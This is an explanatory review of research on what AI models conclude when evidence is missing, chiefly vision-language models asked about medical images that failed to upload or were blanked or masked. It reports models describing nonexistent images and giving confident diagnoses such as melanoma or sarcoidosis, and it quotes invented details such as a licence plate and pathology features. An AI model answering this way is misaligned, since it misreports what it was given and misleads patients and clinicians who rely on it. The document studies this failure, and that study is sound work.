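# What AI models conclude when the evidence is missing

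## What is a default belief?

A default belief is the conclusion an AI model gives when its input holds no evidence that bears on the question. Suppose someone photographs a mole and asks a chatbot about it, but the upload fails, so the model receives only the question. It could reply that no picture arrived, or it could answer "melanoma", describe an irregular border and recommend a biopsy. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), the first large study of such answers, lists a melanoma diagnosis for a skin picture that failed to upload among the dangers of using current models in practice.

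The model received no information about the mole, so its answer must have come from the wording of the question and whatever it learned in training about how such questions are usually answered. Pictures of moles mostly get into textbooks and case reports because something was wrong with the mole, while pictures of harmless ones stay on people's phones. Training on such material may therefore lead a model to answer as though disease were far more common than it is. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven.

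"Belief" here means only a regularity in a model's answers. If a model names melanoma in most of its replies to a question whose picture is missing, melanoma is its default belief, whether or not the model has an inner life or anything like conviction.

Most of the direct evidence concerns vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a pretrained language model is paired with an image encoder that turns a picture into numbers the language model can use. The language model can write a fluent radiology report without using the encoder's output, and readers may not be able to tell from the report.

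Answers also vary from run to run because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so one reply is little evidence of its default. Asadi and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro the same question about a non-existent skin picture 200 times, changing only the random seed, and counted the diagnoses. The default distribution is the share of replies that give each answer. Some replies will be abstentions, in which the model declines to answer or points out that the needed evidence is missing. Abstaining when the evidence is present is also an error, called false abstention.

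### Priors, prevalence and a worked example

A prior is the probability that someone gives to a conclusion before seeing the evidence of the case. For a diagnosis, the natural prior is the prevalence of the disease, the share of a population that has it. The population has to be stated because the prevalence depends on it. Melanoma has one prevalence among all moles, another among moles that people worry about, and a much higher one among moles that a dermatologist decides to remove.

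The case mix of a training collection is the proportions of healthy, mild, severe, common and rare cases in it. These proportions need not match the prevalence in any population. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* (Grunau and Linn, 2018) makes this point about studies of medical tests, in which the share of sick people depends on how many sick and healthy people the researchers decide to include, sometimes for reasons of budget or convenience.

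The strength of a test result as evidence depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The likelihood ratio of a positive test is the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity. It measures how many times more often a positive result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. Radiopaedia's *Likelihood ratios* gives a rule of thumb that a test discriminates reliably if its ratio is above 10. A test with a ratio of 1 has no practical value, according to TheNNT's *Diagnostics and Likelihood Ratios, Explained*.

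Bayes' rule connects these numbers. In its handiest form, the odds of disease after the test equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. (Odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. To get back from odds O to a probability, take O/(1+O).)

Suppose a disease makes up 60% of the cases in a model's training collection and 5% of the patients at the clinic that buys the model. With no evidence, Bayes' rule just gives the prior, which is 60% based on the collection and 5% based on the clinic. Then a scan shows a finding that occurs in 90% of people with the disease and 9% of people without it, so the likelihood ratio is 10.

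- Going by the collection, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5. Ten times that is 15, a probability of about 94%.
- Going by the clinic, the odds are 5/95, or about 0.053. Ten times that is 0.53, a probability of about 34%.

Counting patients gives the same result. Of 2,000 clinic patients, 100 have the disease, and 90 of those show the finding. Of the 1,900 without the disease, 171 also show the finding. So 90 of the 261 patients with the finding have the disease.

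A skewed prior, then, does not go away when the scan arrives. The two priors differ by a factor of 28.5 in odds, and they go on differing by that factor after any finding whatever. To reach 94% from the clinic's starting point would take a likelihood ratio of 285. If the scan lacks the finding, the collection's prior still leaves a 14% chance of disease, where the clinic's leaves 0.6%. (Because the factor is constant, someone who knows the true prevalence can in principle divide it out again.)

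The figures are made up, but Grunau and Linn rework a similar real study. It compared exercise electrocardiograms with angiograms in 350 patients, of whom 227, or 65%, had coronary disease. Of the 148 patients who tested positive, 137, or 93%, had the disease. In a group where only 5% have it, roughly 30 of every 116 people who test positive would have it, or 26%. This assumes that the test's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, which is often not the case.

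A model's prior can be read directly from its default distribution only if the model picks answers in proportion to their probability, so that a prior of 60% yields "disease" in 60% of runs. A model that always gives its most likely answer will name the disease in every run, whether its prior is 60% or 51%. A lopsided default distribution therefore shows which answer has the higher prior, but may not show how much higher.

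Bayes' rule defines a good answer, but vision-language models may not reach their answers by multiplying odds, and they can make cruder errors than starting from the wrong prior. Lotfinia and colleagues tested a small medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, whose answers to questions about chest radiographs were all yes, whichever radiograph it received. In effect, every image had a likelihood ratio of 1 for this model, so its answer was always its default.

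### Four kinds of missing evidence

Evidence can be missing because nothing is attached, the image is blank, it is the wrong image, or the decisive part of the right image is hidden. Researchers have tested all four cases, and how a model behaves in one is a poor predictor of how it behaves in another.

*Nothing attached* covers the case where an upload fails. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) lists some more ordinary ways an image can go missing in hospital software, such as a patient record that links to a scan without including it, or an AI agent that passes on the description of the patient but leaves out the image.

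With *a blank image*, the model does receive a picture, but there is nothing in it. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) gives an example in which a model only partly recognized the problem. Aya-Vision-32B was given a blank image and asked what the opacities in front of the right kidney were. It replied that, based on the image, the opacities were not clearly identifiable, as if the image were a poor scan rather than blank.

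Given *the wrong image*, an unrelated picture, the same model did worse on the same question and reported calcifications. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes wrong images from the same field, such as another chest film, from those from a different field. A cat in place of a chest is easy to spot, and Gemma-4-26B, one of the models Lotfinia and colleagues studied, usually pointed out that there was no chest. Another patient's chest film is harder to spot. If the question is whether the lungs look clear, that film answers it for the wrong person, and a model that reads it correctly is not falling back on a default. The answer can reveal a default only when the question presupposes something the film does not show. People also find these cases hard to judge. Two annotators who checked responses for Ahmed and colleagues disagreed on 46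 of 140 with a wrong image from the same field, compared with 13 of 140 with a blank one.

*The decisive part hidden* means that the model gets the right image, but the part it needs to answer the question is missing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, covered the lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B, a medical model, for a diagnosis. It abstained in 12% of cases and gave a diagnosis in the other 88%, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.

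Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used software to replace lesions with plausible tissue, so that the right answer became "absent" rather than "I cannot tell". They then put the same questions to nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. For 183 cases they had both an erased version and a plain grey rectangle. On the grey rectangles, no model reported the lesion and every model asked for a better image. On the erased images, the models reported the lesion in 42% to 57% of cases. Testing with blank images alone would have missed these errors.

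Some of those reports had a real basis, because the erasing did not always work. Two specialists looked at 36 of the erased images and still saw the finding on 16. But on the 20 they accepted as clean, the nine models together reported it 43% of the time. An erased image also keeps its surroundings, and a model may be drawing on the neighbouring tissue or an instrument in the frame. So these answers probably mix a default with inference from what is left, and nobody has measured the proportions.

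The split shows up in other models too. Lotfinia and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-32B whether various findings were present. It answered yes to 30.5% of the questions with no radiograph attached, but to none when they replaced the radiograph with random noise or the cat image. A claim about a model's default is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the evidence went missing.

### Hallucination and inference from text

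A default is easy to confuse with a hallucination. In the usual sense, a model hallucinates when it adds invented detail to an otherwise valid task, such as a false citation in a real essay or a rib fracture in a report on a real X-ray of intact ribs. In the failed upload, there is no X-ray. Asadi and colleagues use the word *mirage* for an answer that describes or relies on an image the model never received, without disclosing that the image is missing. A mirage can be correct. Most chest films of healthy people are clear, so a model that reports clear lungs for a film it never received will often be right about the patient.

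A default also differs slightly from a mirage, since a model can state a default without producing a mirage, as in "No picture came through, but most moles are harmless." The distinction between a default and a hallucination is less clear when the decisive part of a real image is hidden. If someone erases a polyp from a picture of a bowel and the model still reports it, the report is a hallucination by the ordinary definition, but it may also be the model's default for pictures of bowels.

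Inferences from the accompanying text are harder to distinguish from default beliefs, because they can be medically sound. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) took 60 questions from an Italian medical exam, chosen because they call for an image, and replaced each image with a blank placeholder. GPT-4o declined to answer a question about an endoscopy picture, but it correctly identified a skin lesion as a seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The text of the skin question described a 73-year-old man with a rough, brown, clearly bordered lesion and several more like it, and a doctor might well have made the same diagnosis from that description alone. GPT-4o's answer is therefore not a default belief, because it rests on evidence in the text.

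But GPT-4o's explanation also cited comedo-like openings and pseudo-horn cysts, which a dermatologist sees through a magnifying instrument and which are not among the written details that Felizzi and colleagues list. A model can therefore make a sound inference and still support it with details from an image it was not given. Across the whole exam, the other three models lost fewer than nine percentage points of accuracy without the images. That small drop could reflect inference from the text or memorization of published exam questions, which the experiment did not rule out.

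A default belief is hardest to identify when the prompt contains a little evidence. Vohra asked models to diagnose a picture of "my skin mole" in a prompt that listed one attachment but had no picture attached. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in all 100 runs. When the prompt added "I am a 65-year-old white man", the model named melanoma in 94 of 100. Melanoma is more common in older white men, so some shift toward that diagnosis is legitimate, and Vohra concedes that the experiment cannot distinguish a bias learned in training from a sound estimate of prevalence.

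That concession explains the direction of the shift better than its size. Fewer than one mole in 10,000 ever becomes a melanoma, according to a cancer-centre figure cited in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026). Moles that people photograph are more worrying than moles in general, but the selection would have to be very strong to make melanoma the most likely diagnosis. Another test also counts against the charitable reading. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude went back to refusing every time, although "lesion" is if anything the more ominous word. GPT-5.4, given the same swap with a different patient, gave its most common diagnosis about as often as before.

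## What do models report when the image was never sent?

In most tests, models describe the missing image as though they had it. A few of the newest models do this much less, but the improvement is uneven.

### Phantom-0

The broadest test is Phantom-0, in which Asadi and colleagues sent models 200 open-ended questions about images without attaching the images. The questions are split evenly across 20 categories. Some are medical, such as chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides, while others cover birds, paintings, circuit diagrams, newspapers and satellite views. A typical question is what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. The models received no other instructions and no hint that anything was missing. When a question could be read as a general one, such as what phase the moon is in, the researchers added a request to answer from the image.

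GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate in this test is the share of replies that did neither. It averaged over 60% across the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Adding a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. Asadi and colleagues saw fewer mirages in the companies' own chat apps than through their programming interfaces for developers, but the difference disappeared when the message mentioned an attachment.

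These rates are approximate because the judge saw only the reply. It would count a short, confident answer as a mirage even if the answer described no image, and it could miss an invented description that included the word "possibly". The categories are also small, so one reply changes a model's rate in a category by ten percentage points.

Ahmed and colleagues found similar rates in other models, using a judge with more information. They tested ten models on 1,000 questions from ten domains, pairing each question with a black image, an unrelated image from the same domain and an image from a different domain. The judge, GPT-5.5, had a caption of whatever image the model had received, so it could tell an accurate description of the wrong image from an invented description of the right one. Before any retraining, the models produced mirages on 45% to 88% of these inputs. Two-thirds of the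 inputs were wrong images rather than black ones, so these rates are not directly comparable with those from Phantom-0.

Many of the answers to Phantom-0 were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate with the number BYR 3342 and a crowd of exactly ninety-eight people, and it transcribed a handwritten note as a reminder to check the date on the milk. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a low reasoning setting, read the same nonexistent note as an apology from someone who was "just not strong enough".

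As the two notes suggest, models often gave different answers to the same question. Gemini 3 Pro reported that a newspaper was in Spanish and cited its masthead, but at a lower reasoning setting it reported Chinese. GPT-5 said a tissue slide showed kidney, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it showed heart muscle, and each cited textbook features of that tissue. The models may have different default answers, or they may have much the same wide range of possible answers and have given different ones by chance. Each example is a single reply, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

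The medical examples did not all point to disease either. Asked to interpret a chest X-ray and say whether there were any abnormal findings, GPT-5 wrote a standard radiology report describing a heart of normal size, clear lungs and no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke in the left half of a brain, and Gemini 2.5 Pro described the bleeding and fatty deposits of diabetic eye disease, but their prompts had already suggested these conditions by asking about signs of an acute infarction (the tissue death that a stroke causes) and of diabetic retinopathy. Phantom-0 is therefore good evidence that models answer without an image, but it reveals little about which diagnosis they favour when nobody has suggested one.

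### Two hundred diagnoses of the same missing picture

Better evidence comes from a test in which Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro about five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. The prompts asked the model to describe an image of "my" skin mole, electrocardiogram (ECG), brain MRI, chest X-ray or pathology slide and to give a final diagnosis. Each prompt began with a line falsely stating that one image was attached, imitating the labels that software adds to real uploads. None of the prompts named a disease. The researchers extracted the diagnoses automatically, which gave a distribution of default diagnoses for each kind of image.

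In all five, diseases taken together clearly outnumbered normal findings. Melanoma, carcinoma and ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a heart attack that needs emergency treatment, were among the most common answers. "Normal" and "no diagnosis found" also ranked high. The researchers used "no diagnosis found" for replies that mentioned the missing image, refusals to diagnose for safety reasons and empty replies.

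"Normal" can be common even in a distribution that leans toward disease, because the count has one label for health and many for illness. If, hypothetically, 30% of runs ended in "normal" and the other 70% were spread over ten diseases, "normal" could easily be the most frequent single answer, yet a user who asked once would probably get a disease. Reporting only a model's most frequent answer can therefore hide whether it leans toward health or disease.

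The test covered only one model, and others can behave very differently. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, refused to answer Vohra's mole question every time until the prompt described the patient.

The prompt also encouraged an answer by stating that an image was there and asking for a "final diagnosis", an odd request for a healthy organ. A neutral question might have produced more abstentions, more normal findings or both. Real software produces such prompts when an upload fails after the label has been written, so the set-up is realistic for that failure. It is less informative about a user who forgets to attach a picture.

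A more serious gap is that Asadi and colleagues call the answers biased toward pathology without comparing them with how often such images show disease. That rate differs by field. Laboratories usually prepare a pathology slide because a doctor suspects something, so carcinoma may be a reasonable guess about an unseen slide. Doctors order ECGs much more freely, including as a routine check before surgery, and only a small share show a heart attack in progress. The ECG answers are therefore better evidence of a skewed default than the pathology answers, even if the two distributions look equally alarming. Nobody can say how large the skew is without a stated population for each kind of image.

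### Skin photographs with the lesion covered

MedGemma-4B still gave a diagnosis for 88% of the masked photographs from Wang and colleagues, with basal cell carcinoma as its default. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it called for the most likely condition from a list and, in the version printed in the paper, had no "cannot tell" option. With a different prompt that called for a description of the lesion first, abstention rose to 72%.

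The forced choice explains why the model answered, but not why it favoured basal cell carcinoma. That is not an absurd guess, since the disease is common and the skin around a mask can hold clues such as sun damage. But MedGemma also overused the diagnosis when the lesion was fully visible. In a collection of photographs covering 20 skin conditions, it labelled nearly all the lupus cases as basal cell carcinoma, and it was right about only 17% of the photographs overall.

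MedGemma could describe the features of lupus in detail when Wang and colleagues asked for them in words, so the cause does not seem to be ignorance of the other diseases. Its explanations also could not be relied on to describe what was in the picture. It diagnosed basal cell carcinoma in a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and justified this by citing a "pearly or waxy" lesion that the photograph did not show.

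Wang and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input as it writes. When MedGemma answered directly, only 2.85% of its attention went to the image. This is consistent with the model relying mostly on text, but attention is an indirect measure, and a small share could still carry the decisive information. Wang and colleagues accept that proving reliance on the image would take further controlled experiments.

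The masked-lesion test complements the 200-seed test. It covers only one small model and one field, but it connects the answer the model gives without evidence to errors on real pictures. MedGemma also gave that answer in place of the correct one for patients whose pictures had arrived. A simple check for attachments could catch a default answer that appeared only when an upload failed, but it would not catch these errors.

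### When the missing evidence is text

Researchers have done much less work on missing text. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) partly addresses this gap by testing ten models on tasks that normally supply both text and an image. The experiments removed one or the other and asked the models, among other things, whether the remaining input was sufficient. The median share of inputs that models called insufficient was 11.6% on MM-IMDb, a collection of film posters and plot summaries, and 16.5% on a second collection, GoldenView.

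Low figures like these may be reasonable, since a poster alone may reveal that a film is a horror film. But the models underestimated how much the missing part mattered to their own answers. On MM-IMDb, they predicted that restoring it would change their answer in a median of 8.8% of cases. Restoring it actually changed the answer in 71.0% or 60.6%, depending on how the comparison was set up. Across all the tasks, the actual rate of change was higher than the predicted rate in 78 of 80 combinations of model and condition, so asking a model is a poor way to find out whether it needs the missing evidence.

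*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) provides a medical example with written input. Language models had to use a structured record to explain a prognosis made by a separate prediction model. For some patients, the record lacked a PET brain scan or a spinal fluid test. The record didn't show how the missing result would have affected the prognosis, but the language models made claims about it anyway. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, claimed that the test would change the assessment in far more cases than it would have. The one proprietary model made the opposite error, claiming that the available evidence was enough.

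So models invent conclusions about missing evidence in writing as well as in pictures, and they do not all err in the same direction. But neither experiment is a close equivalent of the 200-seed test. For that, researchers would have to remove the decisive fact from a written case history, run it many times, and count the diagnoses. We would need that kind of evidence to claim that models default to disease when they read an incomplete history.

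### Have newer models improved?

The behaviour became more common between 2024 and 2025. Since then it has become less common in some model families and barely changed in others.

The evidence for the first change comes from comparisons with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer properly without the image. They removed the images and told the models to reply only with an option. Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it frequently refused to answer, while the newer GPT-5 scored 37.7%. Refusing was the right response, even though it lowered GPT-4o's score, because the questions depended on the missing images.

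Gu and colleagues also tried replacing one of the wrong options with "Unknown", which might have served as a way to abstain. Accuracy went up by 5 to 8 percentage points, which suggests that the models mostly ruled "Unknown" out and chose among the rest. (Ruling out one option of five raises the score for a blind guess from 20% to 25%, so most of the gain needs no other explanation.)

Felizzi and colleagues found the same contrast with Italian exam questions. Without the images, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 55.3%, largely because it refused to answer, while GPT-5-mini's fell only from 88.0% to 79.5%. Asadi and colleagues likewise found that the newest version of a model could have a higher mirage rate than its predecessors.

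The best comparison across models for 2026 comes from Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*. They gave 28 models 1,116 questions about laboratory results in chemistry, biology and materials science, such as spectra, gels and microscope images. They had already removed or revised any question that could be answered from the text alone. They then ran the whole set again without the images and counted the replies that cited the missing image and withheld an answer. Across all models, 9.2% of replies did so. The rate varied very widely between models, as a selection of the results shows.

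| Family | Share of answers withheld because the image was missing, from older to newer versions |
|---|---|
| GPT | 13.1% (GPT-5.5), 15.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol), 48.0% (GPT-6 Astra), 48.5% (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Grok | 51.2% (Grok 4.7) |
| Kimi | 14.6% (K2.6), 2.4% (K3), 8.8% (K3.1 Pro) |
| Claude Opus | 0.4% (4.8), 0.0% (5), 3.0% (5.5) |
| Gemini | 1.3% (3.1 Pro), 0.6% (3.5 Flash), 0.8% (4 Argon) |

The test doesn't show what caused the large jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. General ability doesn't explain it, since Gemini 4 Argon scored highest with the images present and almost never withheld an answer without them. Even the models that withheld answers most often still answered about half the questions when the images were missing.

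These percentages understate how often models noticed that the image was missing. The prompt told them to read the question and images carefully and give the correct answer in a fixed format. A reply that mentioned the missing image and then guessed counted as an answer, although it would not be a mirage under the definition used for Phantom-0. Safety filters also blocked some of Claude's replies, and these counted as failures to mention the missing image. The questions also contain a lot of text, so some answers will have been sound inferences. A 0.8% rate of withholding answers therefore does not mean a 99.2% mirage rate.

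The low rate for Gemini 4 Argon is still striking, because Gurram and colleagues got requests for a better image when they sent the same model plain grey rectangles. The two experiments differ in subject and wording, so they are only roughly comparable, but the contrast is consistent with Lotfinia and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-VL-32B responded differently to a missing image than to a meaningless one.

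Newer models also still fail when an image is missing the part they are asked about. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) edited 452 images to remove an essential part of what they showed, then asked nine recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, about that part. The models reported the missing part as visible in 20.6% to 57.1% of the edited images. They answered correctly on 94.2% to 99.8% of the originals, so they understood the question and knew what the part was.

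All nine models were right about 72 of the edited images and wrong about another 73. In repeat tests, each model's verdict on whether the part was missing changed for between 5.5% and 22.6% of the images, but no model's overall accuracy moved by more than four percentage points.

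## Does the default always point to disease?

The default does not always point to disease. Gemini 3 Pro named diseases far more often than normal findings in the 200-seed test, but that result comes from one model and one kind of prompt. Other models report mostly normal findings or give no answer at all, and changing a single word in the prompt can make a model abstain instead of naming a disease.

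### Yes-or-no questions about a missing radiograph

Lotfinia and colleagues asked 1,852 questions of the form "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?", each to be answered with only yes or no. With the original X-rays, the correct answer was yes for about 60% of the questions. The researchers then repeated the questions with no image, with a fixed image of random noise, and with a photograph of a cat. They tested eight systems: five vision-language models, two language models that received only the question, and an image classifier that used the RAD-DINO encoder and received only the image. The table gives the share of yes answers for six of these systems.

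| System | Nothing attached | Random noise | Cat photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | declined every question | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 30.5% | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | 92.6% | receives no pictures | receives no pictures |
| RAD-DINO classifier | needs a picture | 76.6% | 84.0% |

The percentages count only the questions that a system answered. Gemma declined to answer 840 of the questions that came with noise and 1,599 of those that came with the cat, and it answered no to the rest.

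Of the vision-language models, only Gemma, Qwen and the small MedGemma tended to give answers that followed the radiograph when the researchers swapped in another patient's. When the researchers replaced it with noise or a picture of a cat, these three never reported a finding. LLaVA-Med-7B, which is not in the table, and Mistral default to the answer they usually give anyway. LLaVA-Med-7B said yes whatever the picture, while Mistral usually said no, answering yes to only 8.4% of the questions even with the right radiograph attached.

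The two text-only systems leaned in opposite directions. On 452 questions about findings that were present, MedGemma-27B-text answered yes to 415 (91.8%) and DeepSeek-R1-7B to 141 (31.2%). Their prompts differed only in an extra formatting instruction for DeepSeek, so the wording of a question alone does not determine the default. The model family does not determine it either. Despite its label, MedGemma-27B-text is a vision-language model that the researchers ran without images, and the smaller MedGemma-1.5-4B answered yes to 8.1% of the same questions when it was also given only text.

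The RAD-DINO classifier reads no text. It has a separate component for each finding, which can return only "present" or "absent". When given a picture of a cat, it returned "present" for most questions. A system can therefore lean toward disease without a language model, at least if it has no way to abstain.

The "no" answers are hard to interpret. A photograph of a cat does not show pneumonia in a chest X-ray, so "no" is literally true. Lotfinia and colleagues accept that the noise and cat images cannot distinguish a system that finds no evidence from one that recognizes that the picture is not a radiograph. Answers given with no image attached are better evidence of a default. In that condition, the vision-language models in the table answered "yes" between 1.6% and 30.5% of the time, while Gemma declined to answer throughout.

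The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers shortened it to "Is pneumonia present? Yes or No." and allowed a longer reply, MedGemma-27B-text answered none of the 452 questions, mostly declining to do so without more information. Under the original wording, which demanded a single word, it had said yes to more than nine in ten. The short version also dropped the mention of a chest X-ray, so the test does not show which change made the difference. LLaVA-Med-7B, which had always said yes, now mostly returned nothing, even with real radiographs attached. Its few countable answers were noes that the scoring software had picked out of sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number".

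### Does "no" mean healthy?

The yes-or-no form can push answers toward "no" even when no evidence is missing. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five language models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two named options, such as "valid" and "void", and then as a yes-or-no question about the first option. On the English texts, GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times out of 3,394, but gave the equivalent answer, "no", 2,145 times in the yes-or-no version. The other four models also shifted toward "no".

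Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, because four of the five answered "no" to "Do you disagree that ...?" more often than they had chosen the second option under the neutral wording. But answering "no" to that question amounts to choosing the first option, so the first option is the better comparison. All five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen the first option under the neutral wording. GPT-4o, for example, answered "no" 1,476 times but had chosen the first option 2,129 times. The counts fit a tendency to reject the statement under discussion better than they fit a preference for the word "no".

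Either tendency would make a model answer no to "Is pneumonia present?" more often, even if it did not lean toward health. One way to check is to ask whether the lungs are clear. A model that leans toward health should say yes, while a model that tends to reject statements should say no. Lotfinia and colleagues worded every finding question so that yes meant the finding was present, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

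It is unclear how far Braun's finding applies to medical images. The finding comes from text, Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and studies of vision-language models often find the opposite bias. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026), for example, describes a bias toward yes in many kinds of two-answer tasks. It is safest to assume that the form of the question can bias a model in either direction and that researchers have to measure the bias for each model.

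An average over models can hide these differences. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, tested seven vision-language models on three sets of yes-or-no medical questions. Overall, 48.7% of the answers were yes with the real images, and 49.6% were yes with the images removed. But in a typical pairing of model and question set, the share of yes answers moved by about 13 percentage points. These shifts went in different directions and cancelled out in the average.

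The average share of yes answers fell to 30.4% with a black image and to 29.4% with an unrelated medical image from the same question set. Some of the no answers for unrelated images will be correct, because a random scan often lacks the feature that the question asks about. A yes answer also does not always mean disease, since some questions in these sets ask about other things, such as the type of scan.

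Wu and colleagues establish more firmly that the models did not become unsure without the real image. The models gave their chosen answer an average probability of 0.87 with the real image, 0.79 with no image or a black one, and 0.90 with the unrelated image. Accuracy fell from 76% to between 54% and 56%, not far above a coin toss.

### Open requests for a diagnosis

An open request names no finding for the model to accept or reject, and often the only information in the prompt is a description of the patient. Vohra tested the effect of that description with 11,700 calls to three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt reused the wording of the 200-seed test, including the false statement that one image was attached. The supposed image was a chest X-ray, brain MRI or skin mole. Most prompts also contained a sentence such as "I am a 32-year-old Black woman." The twelve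 descriptions combined two ages (32 and 65), two sexes and three words for race (white, Black and brown), and a thirteenth version had no description. Each version ran 100 times for each model and image type. The model had to fill in a form but could abstain by leaving the diagnosis blank.

GPT-5.4 named a diagnosis for every description and every kind of image, though not in every run. The table shows its most common diagnosis for each, with the number of runs out of 100 that gave it.

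| Patient | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Skin mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | pneumonia, 7 | meningioma, 1 | benign mole, 16 |
| White man, 32 | collapsed lung, 54 | multiple sclerosis, 70 | benign mole, 47 |
| White woman, 32 | sarcoidosis, 53 | multiple sclerosis, 72 | benign mole, 42 |
| Black man, 32 | sarcoidosis, 77 | neurosarcoidosis, 34 | benign mole, 43 |
| Black woman, 32 | sarcoidosis, 77 | multiple sclerosis, 32 | benign mole, 50 |
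| Brown man, 32 | sarcoidosis, 31 | neurocysticercosis, 25 | benign mole, 52 |
| Brown woman, 32 | sarcoidosis, 30 | multiple sclerosis, 22 | benign mole, 49 |
| White man, 65 | COPD, 41 | glioma, 63 | melanoma, 40 |
| White woman, 65 | hiatal hernia, 43 | meningioma, 58 | melanoma, 30 |
| Black man, 65 | sarcoidosis, 34 | meningioma, 38 | seborrheic keratosis, 58 |
| Black woman, 65 | sarcoidosis, 34 | meningioma, 61 | seborrheic keratosis, 47 |
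| Brown man, 65 | pulmonary oedema, 18 | glioma, 21 | seborrheic keratosis, 45 |
| Brown woman, 65 | pulmonary oedema, 19 | meningioma, 43 | seborrheic keratosis, 62 |

(Meningiomas and gliomas are tumours, COPD is a chronic lung disease, and neurocysticercosis is a parasitic infection of the brain.)

For the chest and the brain, every entry is something wrong with the patient. For the mole, the most common answer was harmless for ten of the twelve descriptions and when there was no description. GPT-5.4 named a skin diagnosis in only about half of its runs. Among young patients, most of the diagnoses it named were of harmless moles.

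The description changed how often GPT-5.4 answered as well as what it answered. With no description, it named a diagnosis for the chest X-ray in 11% of runs. With a description, the rate averaged 64% for Black patients, 55% for white patients and 34% for brown patients. On brain scans, the rate was highest for white patients, at 68%.

GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease and the most common answer in the chest column, most often for young Black patients. In the United States, the disease is more common among Black adults than among white adults. But sarcoidosis was also the model's leading answer for a 32-year-old white woman, in 53 runs. The model already had a strong tendency to name sarcoidosis for young adults, and race changed how often it did so.

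Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, never named a diagnosis for the brain MRI. For the chest X-ray, it named sarcoidosis in 43 runs for the young Black man and 13 for the young Black woman, and abstained for everyone else. In one of those replies, it explained the diagnosis as "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern", although it had no X-ray to examine. Claude diagnosed melanoma 94 times for the 65-year-old white man and 5 times for a 65-year-old white woman. In the prose accompanying the man's diagnoses, it often noted that the picture was missing.

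Differences in melanoma rates between older white men and women can't justify a drop from 94 to 5. Claude abstained for the woman instead of switching to another diagnosis. The description seems to have mainly affected whether Claude answered, whereas in GPT-5.4 it also changed which disease the model named. A user who asked about a different patient would usually get a request for the image from Claude, but would often get a different disease from GPT-5.4.

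Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always abstained. Its most frequent diagnosis in any condition was a normal chest X-ray, which it gave in 6 of 100 runs with no description. By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro's answers leaned heavily toward disease when Asadi and colleagues made the same false statement about an attachment. The newer version may be better at noticing a missing image. Vohra's form may also have helped, because it asked whether an image was present and whether a diagnosis was possible. Nobody has run both versions with both prompts, so the two explanations can't yet be separated.

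*Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) gave an entirely black image to several systems that write chest X-ray reports. All the existing systems tested still produced text in which CheXbert, a program that tags findings in radiology reports, detected observations. CheXbert also tags findings that a report rules out, so the result does not show that these systems reported disease. A new system designed to select its content from the image wrote a single sentence in which CheXbert tagged no observations.

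### Small changes in wording

Claude stopped defaulting to melanoma when "lesion" replaced "mole", but GPT-5.4's leading diagnosis for a 65-year-old brown woman stayed the same, appearing in 62 runs with "mole" and 65 with "lesion". Vohra takes this as evidence that the two models fail in different ways. That is plausible, but the models were given different patients, and a fair comparison would test the swap on the same descriptions for both.

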